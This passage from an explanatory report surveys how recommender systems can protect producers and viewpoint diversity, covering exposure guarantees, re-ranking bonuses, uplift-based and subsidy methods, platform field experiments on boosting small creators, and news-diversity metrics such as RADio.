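A guaranteed minimum changes the ordinary ranking least, but it can be a bad idea. *Learning with Exposure Constraints in Recommendation Systems* (Ben-Porat and Torkan, 2023) gives an example in which a platform makes 100 recommendations per period. Half the users like only producer 1, the other half like only producer 2, and a good match is worth 1. To stay, producer 1 needs 10 recommendations per period and producer 2 needs 60.

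If the recommender sends every user to their favourite producer, producer 2 receives about 50 recommendations and leaves. Half the users then get nothing they like, so the average benefit falls to about 0.5. Sending ten of the other producer's fans to producer 2 keeps both producers and gives an average benefit of about 0.9.

If 90% of users prefer producer 1, keeping producer 2 means sending it about 50 users who don't like it. The average benefit is then 0.5, compared with 0.9 if producer 2 is allowed to leave. The guarantee therefore nearly halves the average benefit here, although it nearly doubled it in the first case.

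Chance is another reason to guarantee producers a minimum number of recommendations. Suppose each producer needs 40 recommendations and has 50 fans in an average period. In about 3.5% of periods, one of them will still have fewer than 40 fans by chance. Over 200 periods, a platform that never steps in is almost certain to lose a producer. A small, occasional subsidy is enough to prevent this.

Ben-Porat and Torkan prove that two simple rules, always keeping every producer and never subsidizing any, can each lead to a total loss, compared with the best policy, that grows in proportion to the number of users served, $T$. Their own algorithm learns which producers matter while it runs. Under certain conditions its total loss grows roughly as $T^{2/3}$, so a thousand times as many users would cut the loss per user to about a tenth. But if producers keep their thresholds private, no algorithm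 can avoid a loss that grows in proportion to $T$.

### Re-ranking with a bonus

Once a platform has a target, it can move its recommendations towards it by giving a bonus to producers that fall short. A simple version is

$$s'(u,i)=s(u,i)+\lambda\,\max(0,\;t_p-e_p)$$

where $s(u,i)$ is the item's relevance to the user, $t_p$ is the target share of its producer $p$, $e_p$ is the share the producer has had so far, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. The platform needs only its existing scores and a running count of exposure.

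Suppose a user's top item scores 0.80 and comes from a producer above its target. The next item scores 0.74, and its producer has had 8% of exposure against a target of 10%. With $\lambda=5$, the second item gets a bonus of $5\times0.02=0.10$. Its score rises to 0.84, so it now ranks first.

On this list, the producer's exposure rises from 0.63 to 1. If we weight relevance by position in the same way, the value of the two items to the user falls from 1.267 to 1.245, about 1.7%. When the producer reaches 9%, the bonus shrinks to 0.05, so the item scores 0.79 and stays in second place.

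Unlike a strict quota, the bonus also limits how much relevance the user can lose in each swap. An item can overtake another only if the gap in relevance is smaller than the bonus, so no such swap here can lower relevance by more than 0.10.

The main weakness is that a shortfall in exposure is a poor measure of need. A producer below its target may earn a good living elsewhere, or may be about to leave regardless.

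X's author-diversity step is related but much more limited, since it counts repeats only within one feed. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5* (2026), a reading of the code X published in August 2026, an author's first post in a feed keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75% and the fourth about 34%, with a floor of 25%. These figures fit $0.25+0.75\times0.5^k$, where $k$ is the number of earlier posts by the same author. If one author has two posts that both score 0.80, the second drops to 0.50, below another author's post at 0.51.

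#### Adding the correction after training

*Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trains a small neural network to choose a separate correction for each user and item, whereas a fixed formula treats all shortfalls of the same size alike. The original recommender stays frozen, so a platform can change its fairness target without retraining the whole system.

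Li and colleagues train the network both to bring producers' exposure close to the target and to keep items that users chose near the top. Ordinary sorting makes this training difficult, because a tiny change in a score either leaves the order unchanged or makes two items swap places. They therefore use a smooth approximation in which each item has a probability of landing in each position.

Li and colleagues tested the method on two sets of Amazon reviews, with brands as the producers, and on beer ratings, with brewers as the producers. The next table shows the results with a standard matrix-factorization recommender. Accuracy is NDCG, which measures how near the top the system places the items users chose. The effective numbers of producers are calculated from the entropy and the variation in exposure that the paper reports.

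| Data | Accuracy | Gini | Effective number (entropy) | Effective number (1/HHI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty products | −5.7% | 0.73 → 0.63 | 67 → 82 | 37 → 32 |
| Films and TV | −6.2% | 0.77 → 0.64 | 23 → 34 | 16 → 19 |
| Beer | −13.5% | 0.94 → 0.85 | 120 → 220 | 68 → 70 |

The method reduced accuracy by 6% to 13%, a loss Li and colleagues call "negligible". That description is hard to accept, though the method kept more accuracy than the eight alternatives they tested.

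The last column is more surprising. For beauty products, the Gini coefficient and entropy show exposure becoming more even, but the HHI shows it becoming more concentrated. This can happen if small producers and the very largest both gain exposure while those in between lose it.

The exposure target may have contributed. Li and colleagues divided producers into the top 20%, the middle 60% and the bottom 20% by past exposure, and their target gave each group a third of the total. Because the middle group is three times as large as either of the others, its average member gets only a third as much exposure as theirs. The target therefore treats the groups equally but not the individual producers, though a platform could set a different one.

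The test also used past choices, so although it can show that exposure became more even by some measures, it can't show that this kept any brand or brewer in business.

### Predicting how much a recommendation helps

One more recommendation may matter a great deal to a new musician and hardly at all to a star. EcoAgent, a system proposed by Zhan, Christakopoulou and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Content Provider Aware Recommender Systems*, tries to predict this difference, called the producer's *uplift*. It values a recommendation at

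$$R=(1-\lambda)\,Q_{\text{user}}+\lambda\,\big(Q_{\text{producer}}^{\text{shown}}-Q_{\text{producer}}^{\text{not shown}}\big)$$

where each $Q$ is a predicted long-term benefit and $\lambda$ runs from 0 (only users count) to 1 (only producers count).

The two items in the re-ranking example are worth 0.80 and 0.74 to the user. If a producer's satisfaction grows with the logarithm of the recommendations it has received, going from 100 to 101 raises it by about 0.01, and going from 4 to 5 raises it by about 0.22. If the first item comes from the established producer and the second from the newcomer, their combined scores at $\lambda=0.2$ are 0.642 and 0.636, so the system shows the established producer's item. At $\lambda=0.3$ the scores are 0.563 and 0.584, so it shows the newcomer's.

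Each recommendation also affects the producers that the system passes over, and calculating all those effects would be impractical on a large platform. Zhan and colleagues show that the system only needs to calculate the uplift for the chosen producer if the others' reactions to being passed over don't depend on who was chosen. This assumption would fail if, for example, a rival's success discouraged them.

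EcoAgent needs histories of both users and producers, which it feeds to two neural networks that predict their future benefit. No platform can observe what a producer would have done without a recommendation the producer received, so EcoAgent estimates this by deleting the recommendation from the producer's history and predicting again. Errors in the model therefore lead directly to errors in the estimated uplift.

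#### When it worked and when it didn't

Zhan and colleagues tested EcoAgent in a simulation with 50 users and 10 producers over 20 rounds. Producers could make more content, change topics or leave, and no new ones arrived. The results depended on how producers responded to attention:

- **Diminishing returns.** When each extra recommendation mattered less to producers who already had many, EcoAgent favoured the less established ones. With $\lambda$ up to 0.6, producers were more satisfied and users lost little. At some settings users were even better off than under a system that considered only them.
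- **Constant returns.** When every recommendation helped every producer equally, the system had no way to tell who needed help, and changing $\lambda$ made little difference.
- **Unequal but constant returns.** When one group of producers gained more from each recommendation than another, EcoAgent favoured the responsive group. Total producer satisfaction rose, but the number of producers who stayed *fell*, because more of the other group left.

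The last result shows a flaw in the objective. Because it adds up satisfaction across producers, a large gain for those who would have stayed anyway can outweigh the loss of those who leave. Zhan and colleagues suggest instead predicting the change in each producer's probability of staying. That would fit the goal better, but departures are rarer than uploads or views, so a model would have less data to learn from.

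### Subsidizing the creators users would miss

*Designing Sustainable Recommender Systems* (Huang, 2025) proposes giving creators extra demand according to their *sensitivity* (how easily demand can encourage them to produce) and their *contribution* (how important they are to users overall). It uses both because a creator may respond strongly to demand and still add little for users.

The simplest way to combine them is to multiply. If an extra recommendation leads to 0.05 more videos, and each video adds 4 units of benefit across all users, the recommendation has a future value of 0.2 beyond its value to the person who sees it. Some invented cases show how this differs from helping everyone who is small:

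| Creator | Extra videos per recommendation | Benefit per video | Future value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist with few rivals | 0.05 | 4 | 0.20 |
| Established star | 0.001 | 20 | 0.02 |
| Small creator of near-copies | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Hobbyist who posts regardless | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The subsidy goes mainly to the specialist, whose work users would miss and who might otherwise make less of it. The star is also valuable, but both the star and the hobbyist would keep making videos without the subsidy.

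Huang proves that, within the model, the algorithm maximizes users' long-term benefit. It accounts for how one user's choice affects what other users can watch later, the externality in the six-user example. It also avoids EcoAgent's problem with responsive producers, since a producer's strong response counts only if users benefit from it.

A creator's contribution is hard to estimate because it depends on who else is on the platform. The specialist's score would fall sharply if a close rival joined. Huang uses a deep-learning model based on computer vision to calculate how the distribution of creators affects the benefit to users across the system. Using data from a large content platform, Huang reports that the algorithm encourages valuable creators and sustains users' long-term experience.

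Sensitivity, or how much creators' uploads depend on the size of their audience, is just as important. Randomly varying creators' exposure would help measure it. A correlation between views and uploads is not enough, because uploading more can also bring in more viewers.

### Reserving traffic for newcomers

The methods based on predictions work poorly for creators with no history, so platforms can set aside some traffic to learn about them. X does this on a small scale. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that in each feed, X's system can pick one post with fewer than 1,000 impressions by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, and raise its score to roughly that of the 15th or 16th post.

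A feed has 35 posts, and Wu and colleagues' weights would give the one in 15th place about 2.5% of the total exposure. The post may end up lower, because X later multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75. The code also includes a more sophisticated option, off by default, that would choose the post using uncertain estimates of how much people will like it.

TikTok also deliberately sends traffic to emerging creators through its For You feed, according to *Dynamic Traffic Allocation for Revenue Maximization on Creator Economy Platforms* (Wang, Feng and Wan, 2026).

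#### Comparing newcomers in both orders

Random exploration can waste traffic. It can also be unfair, because two channels with equal exposure can get very different results depending on what their viewers have already found. Someone who has already found an excellent cooking channel may ignore a good one that appears next, while someone who hasn't found one may follow it at once.

In *The Order of Recommendation Matters*, Jaoua, Pagan and colleagues (2025) address this by having the platform show every pair of new creators in both orders. Three creators form six ordered pairs, so the platform divides users into six equal groups and shows each group one pair, one creator at a time. A user follows the first creator, and follows the second only if that one is better.

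With three creators and one user per group, the best creator gets four followers, the second-best gets three and the third gets two. In general, with $n$ creators and $k$ users per group, the creator of rank $i$ gets $k(2n-i-1)$ followers. After this short phase, the platform can use any recommender.

In 20,000 simulated runs, each creator reached at least the rank it deserved for its quality in 80% or more of cases. When recommendations were based on popularity or chance, the worst-off creator did so in only 57% or 58% of cases. Users were no less satisfied. The benefit was smaller on platforms where some creators already had an unearned lead.

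The number of users needed grows quickly. A hundred creators form 9,900 ordered pairs. If users judge correctly 90% of the time, then by the formula of Jaoua and colleagues it takes 22 users per pair, or almost 218,000 in total, to be 95% sure that the best creator comes out ahead. At 70% accuracy, it takes 266 per pair, or about 2.6 million in total.

The method also assumes that everyone agrees on who is best, which may be roughly true of instructional videos but not of music. It is meant to rank producers by quality, so it gives good newcomers a better chance but does not protect those who come last.

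### Investing only in promising creators

A company might support new creators purely as an investment. Wang and colleagues ask how a platform should divide its traffic if it earns money both from advertising and from followers who pay subscriptions. In the simpler version of their model, the long-term value of sending one more viewer to creator $i$ is

$$\Psi_i=\rho_i\left[1+\frac{r}{\delta}\,p\,\rho_i\left(1-\frac{S_i}{m_i}\right)\right]$$

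where $\rho_i$ is the creator's *capability*, meaning how well they turn views into revenue and followers. $S_i$ is their current number of followers and $m_i$ is the most they could ever have. The other symbols describe subscription fees ($r$), how readily viewers become followers ($p$), and how heavily the platform discounts future income ($\delta$). The platform sends each viewer to the creator with the highest value.

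Suppose $pr/\delta=2$ and a star has a capability of 2. Once the star has every possible follower, an extra view is worth 2. The value of a view for a newcomer with no followers depends on capability:

- At a capability of 0.7, it is $0.7\times(1+1.4)=1.68$. This is less than 2, so the newcomer never gets any traffic.
- At 1.0, it is $1\times(1+2)=3$. The platform promotes this creator until the value falls to 2, which happens at half of the followers they could have had.
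- At 1.5, it is $1.5\times(1+3)=6$, and the creator eventually reaches 89% of their potential.

The cut-off in this example is about 0.78. A platform that ignored the future would send everyone to the star, so planning ahead supports more creators.

When followers attract more followers by word of mouth, the best policy can temporarily send all traffic to a creator whose current value is lower, to start this growth. Wang and colleagues found that simple rules could lose up to 25% of revenue compared with the best policy. The rules that worked best did not simply favor the creators who were currently ahead, and a rule that used creators' observed follower growth came close to the best result without needing perfect information.

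### Setting the weight between users and producers

Re-ranking bonuses and EcoAgent both require the platform to choose a value for $\lambda$. It can try several values, plot what users lose against what producers gain, and choose a point on the curve. Or it can set a maximum acceptable loss of accuracy and do as much for producers as that limit allows. Either way, the value is meaningful only within that system. For example, a $\lambda$ of 0.6 worked in Zhan and colleagues' simulation because of the units they used for satisfaction.

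The measure of fairness also affects which version of a model is chosen. Li and colleagues chose the version of their model with the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness, and measured fairness mainly with the Gini coefficient. If they had used the HHI, they might have chosen a different version for beauty products.

Huang's rule and the revenue model avoid a separate weight by measuring everything in one unit, either benefit to users or money. Producers therefore count only as a means of increasing that benefit or money.

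### Who bears the cost?

Farastu, Mattei and Burke (2022), in *Who Pays?*, define the cost of producer fairness to user $j$ as

$$\delta_j=U(j,\text{ordinary list})-U(j,\text{adjusted list})$$

where $U$ is the list's value to that user. The total cost is the sum over all users, and platforms usually report the average.

A small average loss can hide large losses for a few users. Suppose a rule requires one item from a little-known producer in every list. Of 100 users, 95 have broad tastes and lose 0.01 each, while five want something very specific and lose 0.50 each, which is half the value of a perfect recommendation. The average loss is only about 0.03. Farastu and colleagues suggest that fans of mainstream items might be among those who lose most, because a broader range of content would displace the items they came for.

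Wu and colleagues try to spread the loss evenly, so that each user's list keeps the same proportion of its original quality. Another approach is to promote lesser-known producers mainly to users with varied tastes, who mind least. This reduces the total loss, but the same users bear it repeatedly.

It also gives people a reason to hide their tastes, which Farastu and colleagues call *bossiness*. For example, a film fan might lose 3 points of satisfaction when the system promotes small studios to her. If she watches only blockbusters for a while, the system stops promoting them, but her recommendations get 1 point worse because they are based on a misleading viewing history. She is 2 points better off, and either other users see more films from small studios or those studios lose exposure. Few people would plan this, but a system can still penalize users for being flexible.

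A platform can limit the problem by capping each user's loss. The methods Farastu and colleagues describe calculate everyone's recommendations at once to balance all the limits together, but real platforms serve people as they arrive and don't know who will come next. Requiring a minimum contribution from every user is easier, but users may learn to ignore an item that always appears and rarely suits them.

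#### Advice instead of exposure

If changing the ranking hurts users, a platform could leave it alone and try to influence what creators make. *Enhancing Long-Term Welfare in Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes sending creators suggestions, such as a genre likely to attract more clicks. The platform can see what everyone is making and watching, but each creator sees only their own results and may keep adding to a genre without knowing it is overcrowded. TikTok and YouTube already suggest trending content to creators, which could worsen overcrowding if many follow the same advice.

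The proposed system learns from experience which suggestions to send creators, given the current mix of genres. In simulations with language models playing the users and creators, it produced more clicks in the long term than methods that re-rank items to help smaller creators. Real creators may be less willing to change genre than simulated ones. Because the system is designed to increase clicks, it would steer creators towards a neglected genre only if enough people wanted that genre.

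## What happened when platforms shifted exposure to smaller producers?

Simulations show how a design works if people behave as the model assumes. Since 2021, several video platforms have tried similar changes on real people by hiding star creators from some viewers, giving small creators extra exposure, or reserving places in the feed for new videos. Viewing changed by less than 2% where researchers measured it, and creators who got more attention posted somewhat more. How much other creators lost is less clear.

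### What viewers give up

In January 2021, a large video platform hid some popular creators from a tenth of its users for eight days, while another tenth kept the normal feed. In *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues call it Platform V and put its daily audience at more than 380 million people in 2023. The platform chose the hidden creators at random from its most-followed 0.3%. Although they made up fewer than one in 2,000 of all creators, the average popularity of creators in the first group's feeds fell by about 26%, and that group spent 1.34% less time watching.

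That figure comes from 100,000 people who had both watched and uploaded videos in the previous month. People who do both supply about 90% of the platform's videos but account for about 30% of viewing. People who only watch may have reacted differently.

*Viewer Traffic Allocation for Small Creator Development*, by Hu, Huang and Zhang, describes an experiment that reduced small creators' exposure instead. For eleven days in December 2022, a short-video platform in Asia removed half of all small creators' videos from the pool of candidates for 4.5 million viewers and left the pool unchanged for 9.1 million others. Small creators were those with fewer than 1,000 followers, about 99% of all creators. Watch time rose by 0.33%.

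Both results suggest that the average viewer slightly prefers bigger creators. Viewers on this platform watched at least 90% of the video in about 16% of views of small creators' videos and 36% of views of other creators' videos.

Hu and colleagues report that heavy viewers reacted differently from light ones. With half of small creators' videos gone, light viewers watched roughly 0.4% more and heavy viewers about 0.1% less. Heavy viewers matter commercially because they did 42% of the watching, despite being a few percent of the audience at most. The difference between the two groups is statistically significant, but the fall among heavy viewers is not. The published estimates imply a drop of 61 units with a standard error of about 42, so heavy viewers may not have changed how much they watched.

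Hu and colleagues explain the result by suggesting that heavy viewers like variety and small creators supply it. The evidence for this is thin. Heavy viewers watched more than 30 categories of video on average, and the change reduced that average by about 0.06 of a category. A typical small creator does spread videos more evenly over topics than a bigger one, with an HHI (a measure of concentration) of 0.10 compared with 0.15. But this measures variety within one creator's work, not across creators. A thousand specialists with one topic each would all have an HHI of 1, and together they could cover a thousand topics.

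### More varied recommendations

A platform can also diversify what it recommends without favouring small creators. *The Effects of Diversity in Algorithmic Recommendations on Digital Content Consumption* (Chen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which a global music-streaming service randomly gave some users a more diverse selection of videos. Overall, their consumption did not become more varied, and the number of days on which they clicked fell slightly.

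Active users responded better. For every 1% increase in the diversity of their recommendations, the diversity of what they consumed rose by 0.55%, and they consumed as much as before. The service could predict these users' tastes more accurately, which probably helped it find unfamiliar videos they would like. It knew less about newer or occasional users, who might need a different approach.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Full-stage Diversified Recommendation*, compared several methods on a short-video platform with over 100 million daily users. The tests lasted 3 to 13 days and involved more than ten million people. Three of the six versions show how differently the methods worked:

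| Change to the recommender | Repetition among neighbouring videos | Categories seen per user | Average time on the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra candidates from less certain categories | −1.1% | +1.3% | −0.03% |
| Scores adjusted for how well each category usually does | −3.3% | +3.4% | +0.14% |
| A diversity term for each run of ten videos | −4.6% | −0.2% | +0.02% |

The diversity term was best at separating similar videos, but people saw slightly fewer categories over the whole test. It could mix a person's usual categories more thoroughly without adding new ones. Adjusting the scores led people to see more categories than with the diversity term, because it stopped generally popular categories from filling the top places.

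None of the six versions changed average time on the platform by more than 0.15%, so platforms can apparently add this kind of variety without losing much engagement. But Li and colleagues measured variety by category, and the same few producers could have supplied all the extra categories.

### Do creators make more when they get more attention?

From March 18 to April 1, 2022, the platform that Hu and colleagues studied ran a separate experiment on 960,401 small creators. It gave half of them extra weight in the ranking, which increased their exposure by 266%. These creators posted 5.87% more videos than the others, gained almost four times as many new followers, and replied more often to comments. The share of viewers who liked or commented on their videos did not change detectably, so the extra videos don't seem to have been worse.

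The response in output is real but weak. If uploads rise by a constant percentage for each percentage increase in exposure, the rate is

$$\frac{\ln 1.0587}{\ln 3.66}\approx0.044$$

At that rate, doubling a creator's exposure would raise output by about 3%. Applying Huang's subsidy rule requires estimates like this, because the rule favours creators whose output depends on their audience. The two-week test may have been too short to show the full response, though. Only about 19% of the creators posted during it, and someone who has stopped making videos may need longer to start again.

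The benefits also went disproportionately to small creators who were already doing well. Hu and colleagues found that the boost led the most-viewed small creators, 0.83% of the sample, to post more extra videos each than the rest did, although their percentage increase was smaller (about 3% compared with 6%). By the published estimates, this group gained roughly a third of all the extra followers, so a programme for small creators can create new inequality among them.

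#### Encouragement without exposure

In the Platform V experiment, people who saw fewer videos by stars uploaded 2.71% more videos than those with the normal feed, even though their own videos got no special treatment. Their videos attracted about as many likes, comments and shares as before, and they did not have more followers at the end.

Zeng and colleagues suggest two reasons. People who watch less have more time to make videos, and people who see less-famous creators may feel they have a chance too. The experiment can't separate the two, because people watched less and saw less-famous creators at the same time.

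To work out how far a platform should go, the researchers built a model in which the appeal of making a video is

$$b_0+b_1\frac{\tilde q}{q}$$

where $\tilde q$ is the typical follower count of the creators a person sees, $q$ is the person's own follower count, and $b_1$ is negative. Someone with 100 followers who sees creators with 100,000 faces a ratio of 1,000. Cutting the popularity of the recommended creators by a quarter lowers that ratio by 250. For someone with 10,000 followers, the same change lowers it only from 10 to 7.5. The model therefore implies that the smallest creators gain the most encouragement, but the researchers chose a formula with this pattern in it.

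Their simulations suggest that for several groups of users, the platform would do best to recommend somewhat less popular creators. Given the measured effects, the platform benefits from this change if it values a 1% rise in uploads at least half as much as a 1% rise in viewing. Uploads may not be worth that much if almost no one watches most of the extra videos.

### Who lost the exposure?

Unless people watch more in total, boosted creators gain views only by taking them from others. Hu and colleagues measured the gap in output between boosted creators and the rest. If the rest posted less because they had lost views, that gap overstates the increase in total output.

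This bias was probably small in their test. The platform has well over a hundred million creators, so boosting 480,000 of them took few views from each of the others. That loss would matter much more if the platform boosted every small creator. If small creators get 10% of all views, giving each of them 266% more would raise their share to about 37% and cut everyone else's views by about 30%. If larger creators responded as weakly as small ones, they would then post about 1.5% fewer videos. If small creators already had 30% of views, the same boost would be impossible because it would require 110% of all views.

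#### Splitting the audience and the creators together

Ordinary experiments on viewers miss such effects, as in the six-user example, because both groups of viewers share the same creators. Researchers at Google and Meta avoided this problem by dividing creators as well as viewers, so that each group worked like a small separate platform.

*Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment by Google on one of the largest short-video platforms. One group of users had the normal recommender. For the other, the platform reserved some places for new videos and for older ones that few people had seen. In the paper's example, 5% of users see only a matching 5% of the videos. The proportions need to match because 5% of users could have little effect on how well videos do across the entire catalogue.

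A reserved place was only a start. Once a video had received a set number of positive responses, it lost the extra help and had to compete normally. The researchers then counted how many videos did well *after* that point:

| Further positive responses received | Time allowed | Change in the number of videos |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 7 days | +119% |
| More than 1,000 | 7 days | +59% |
| More than 10,000 | 3 months | +48% |
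| More than 1 million | 3 months | +51% |
| More than 10 million | 3 months | +54% |

This is the most encouraging result for helping newcomers. The increase at the highest levels suggests that the normal recommender had under-recommended videos with mass appeal as well as niche ones. The gap in early successes also widened over time, which Su and colleagues attribute to creators in the exploring group making more videos that attracted an audience.

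Total viewing almost certainly didn't grow by half, so much of the attention must have come from other videos, perhaps older hits, though the counts don't show which. The counts are also of videos rather than creators, so one creator with ten new hits would add as much as ten creators with one each.

Short-term engagement often falls when a platform explores, but Su and colleagues argue that viewers benefit in the long run from a larger stock of successful videos. To test this, they hid a random part of the catalogue from some users for four weeks and tracked how many satisfied users the platform had each day. This is a reasonable way to estimate the value of a larger catalogue, though four weeks is a short test.

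#### Instagram's test of new posts

*User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators* (Yao, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a three-week test on Instagram Reels that used the same kind of split, with 3% of users and 3% of creators in each group. The paper gives no dates for the test. Instagram normally considers showing a user only the 1% of new posts that suit them best. The test relaxed this limit, to as much as the top 90%, for groups of users whose satisfaction had lagged. The aim was to give creators a reason to serve people they had neglected.

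Users liked 1.13% more of the videos they saw, and the number of topics each person watched rose by 0.71%. Posts less than two hours old got 3.7% more views. Likes per view rose by 0.43% in the largest groups of users and by 1.36% in the smallest, but groups in the second-largest size band gained the most, at 1.40%.

Yao and colleagues see this as a sign that creators began to make more for neglected audiences. But the same gains could come from better matching of posts that creators would have made anyway, and the evidence on creators themselves is weak. The number of creators active each day rose more among those with over 1,000 followers (0.17%) than among the rest (0.06%). For the larger creators, the change was −0.2% in the first week, +0.24% in the second and +0.48% in the third, which could be the start of a slow response or chance.

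Splitting the platform this way left users in both of Instagram's groups with far fewer creators to choose from than normal. A niche with 100 creators would have only about three in each group. Finding an extra good video may therefore be worth more to these users than it would be on the full platform.

### After a boost ends

A temporary boost might be enough to help new producers if people's responses give the recommender data that it would otherwise lack.

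Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, found signs of this in a campaign unrelated to small producers. From April 29 to May 6, 2022, a Chinese short-video platform promoted clips of 28 celebrities telling people to go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it ranked these clips higher for a random tenth of users, until each had been shown one. The researchers followed 200,000 users, half of them from this group.

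The campaign backfired, raising night-time use by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. Total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks after the boost ended, and night-time use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

The mix of videos changed too. Over those eight weeks, games' share of recommendations was 3.9% higher than in the control group, while the shares for books and current affairs were 2.4% and 1.3% lower. These are relative differences, so games made up about 4.07% of the feed rather than 3.92%. Categories popular with fans of celebrity videos generally gained. Luo and colleagues conclude that the recommender learned from people's responses to the celebrity clips and then changed what it showed them.

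The effect is surprisingly large, given that only about 18% of the treated group saw any of the clips. One possible explanation is that the algorithm learned from the campaign. Another is that the campaign got people into the habit of staying up late, so they saw more of whatever does well at night, which may include games. The feeds had not returned to normal two months later.

A few weeks of support might have lasting benefits for small producers, as the videos in Google's test did well after they lost their reserved places. In the Spotify podcast test, however, the effects faded quickly once the personalized shelf lost its prominent place. A boost for one kind of producer can also take exposure from others who had no connection with it, and a platform that checks only the boosted videos will miss this.

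### Comparing the gains with the costs

Four of these tests measured what producers did or how well their work performed. Their headline figures look very different, partly because the tests counted different things and different people.

| Test | When it ran | Result for producers | Cost to viewers | Does the result include creators who lost exposure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | January 2021 | 2.71% more uploads by people who saw fewer stars | 1.34% less viewing by the same people | No, the hidden stars are not in it |
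| Hu and colleagues, creators | March–April 2022 | 5.87% more uploads by boosted creators | Not measured in this test | No |
| Su and colleagues | By 2023 | About 50% more videos with lasting success | Often a short-term loss of engagement | Yes, within each group |
| Yao and colleagues | By 2024 | 0.06% to 0.17% more active creators | None found; likes per view rose | Yes, within each group |

The 0.33% gain for viewers when small creators' videos disappeared and the 5.87% rise in output come from different experiments, months apart. The first hid half of all small creators' videos and the second boosted a small fraction of creators, so the 0.33% doesn't measure what viewers would lose in return for the 5.87%. A platform would need both effects from one policy to judge whether the added output was worth the loss to viewers.

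The closed groups at Google and Instagram give the best evidence on whether producers gain overall, because one creator's loss counts against another's gain in the same group. The results point in the same direction but differ greatly in size. The number of active creators on Instagram barely rose, while many more videos succeeded in Google's test, though those videos did not necessarily come from more producers.

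#### From three months to several years

The longest of these results covers three months. None of the tests shows how many producers would stay, how many would join, or how evenly they would share the audience after years of such a policy.

Short-term results could overstate or understate the long-term effects. Creators may work harder when attention suddenly increases, then get used to it. If a platform became known for helping newcomers, more people might start posting, which would add variety but leave each creator with less of the extra exposure. Viewers who watch 1.34% less in the first week might gradually leave for a rival platform, or come to like the new creators.

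The people in these tests also differ from many of the producers that a diversity policy is meant to protect. Platform V doesn't pay people for uploading, and most of its users make videos as a hobby. A local newspaper or specialist publisher has wages to pay. It may keep publishing at the same rate as its audience shrinks and then close, so tracking its output would give little warning. None of these experiments involved news publishers, shops or the sources that AI search engines cite.

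A closed split would be difficult to run for years because people in a 3% group would lose access to 97% of the platform's creators. A company could instead introduce the policy in some countries or languages and compare them with others over several years. Creators and viewers who share a language mostly interact with each other, so fewer effects would spread between groups. But the company would be comparing only a few dozen markets instead of millions of users, so it could only distinguish a large effect from the ordinary differences between markets.

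## Can a system protect the diversity of news sources and viewpoints?

A platform can set a target share of exposure for each news outlet, just as it can for each musician. Viewpoints are harder to protect because they don't correspond neatly to outlets. Someone has to classify each article and decide which differences between articles matter.

The available labels are crude. In a test on articles from Microsoft's MSN News, *RADio* (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2024) used software to find the politicians and parties each article named, and treated those names as the article's viewpoint. An article attacking a party therefore gets the same label as one praising it. To detect minority voices, it looked for people in the text who had no Wikipedia page. That rule probably counts a company's press officer as a minority voice but not a famous civil rights campaigner. *Democratizing News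 Recommenders* (2025) instead labels articles by their frame, the angle a story takes, such as treating immigration as an economic or a security matter.

### Four theories of what readers should see

Perfect labels would still leave open how much of each viewpoint to show. Helberger (2019), in *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders*, argues that the answer depends on what a democracy needs from its citizens, and describes four kinds of recommender:

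- **Liberal.** Citizens mainly need to vote, and otherwise they may read what they like, even if that means cat videos. The recommender follows their interests and must not deliberately exclude any opinion. Popular ideas can take the best places, since nobody has a right to an audience.
- **Participatory.** Citizens take an active part in politics, so they need to know the main views in society. The recommender shows these roughly in proportion to their support, and might nudge a reader of celebrity news towards politics.
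- **Deliberative.** Citizens should test their opinions against other people's. The recommender gives different views equal space and prefers a calm tone. It can also use what it knows about a reader to find arguments that this person has not met.
- **Critical.** Established opinion drowns out some groups, so the recommender gives marginalized voices extra prominence, including angry or provocative ones.

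A feed that shows someone only what they already care about fails under the deliberative theory but can be beneficial under the liberal one, because it may help experts deepen their knowledge. Helberger concludes that there is no gold standard for diverse recommendations. An auditor who calls a feed "not diverse enough" is therefore relying on a theory, even if the audit doesn't name it.

### Measuring the distance from a target

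RADio turns these theories into numbers. It compares two distributions: $Q$, what the recommender shows, and $P$, a reference that the news organization chooses. The distance between them is

$$D(P,Q)=\sqrt{H\!\left(\tfrac{P+Q}{2}\right)-\tfrac12H(P)-\tfrac12H(Q)}$$

where $H$ is Shannon entropy, here with logarithms to base 2. The result is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. Items count in proportion to 1 divided by their rank, so in a list of four articles the first gets 48% of the exposure and the others get 24%, 16% and 12%.

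The same formula serves five measures. *Calibration* compares the recommendations with a reader's history, *fragmentation* compares them with what other readers see, and *activation* concerns how emotional the articles are. The other two concern viewpoints: *representation* covers the views themselves, and *alternative voices* covers whether the people expressing them belong to a minority. Vrijenhoek and colleagues match the theories to different targets:

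| Theory | Share for each viewpoint | Differences between readers' feeds | Emotional tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | No target | Large | No target |
| Participatory | In proportion to how common it is | Small | Medium |
| Deliberative | Equal | Small | Low |
| Critical | In inverse proportion to how common it is | No target | High |

Suppose 80% of the available articles about a new tax support it and 20% oppose it. A proportional target is 80/20, an equal target is 50/50 and an inverse target is 20/80. The next table shows how far three possible lists are from each target.

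| List of four articles | Opponents' share of exposure | Distance from 80/20 | Distance from 50/50 | Distance from 20/80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three supporting, then one opposing | 12% | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| One opposing, then three supporting | 48% | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| Three opposing, then one supporting | 88% | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

Each of the three lists is the best for one target. The first two have the same split of articles between the two sides, but moving the opposing article from last place to first quadruples its exposure and makes the list almost perfectly balanced.

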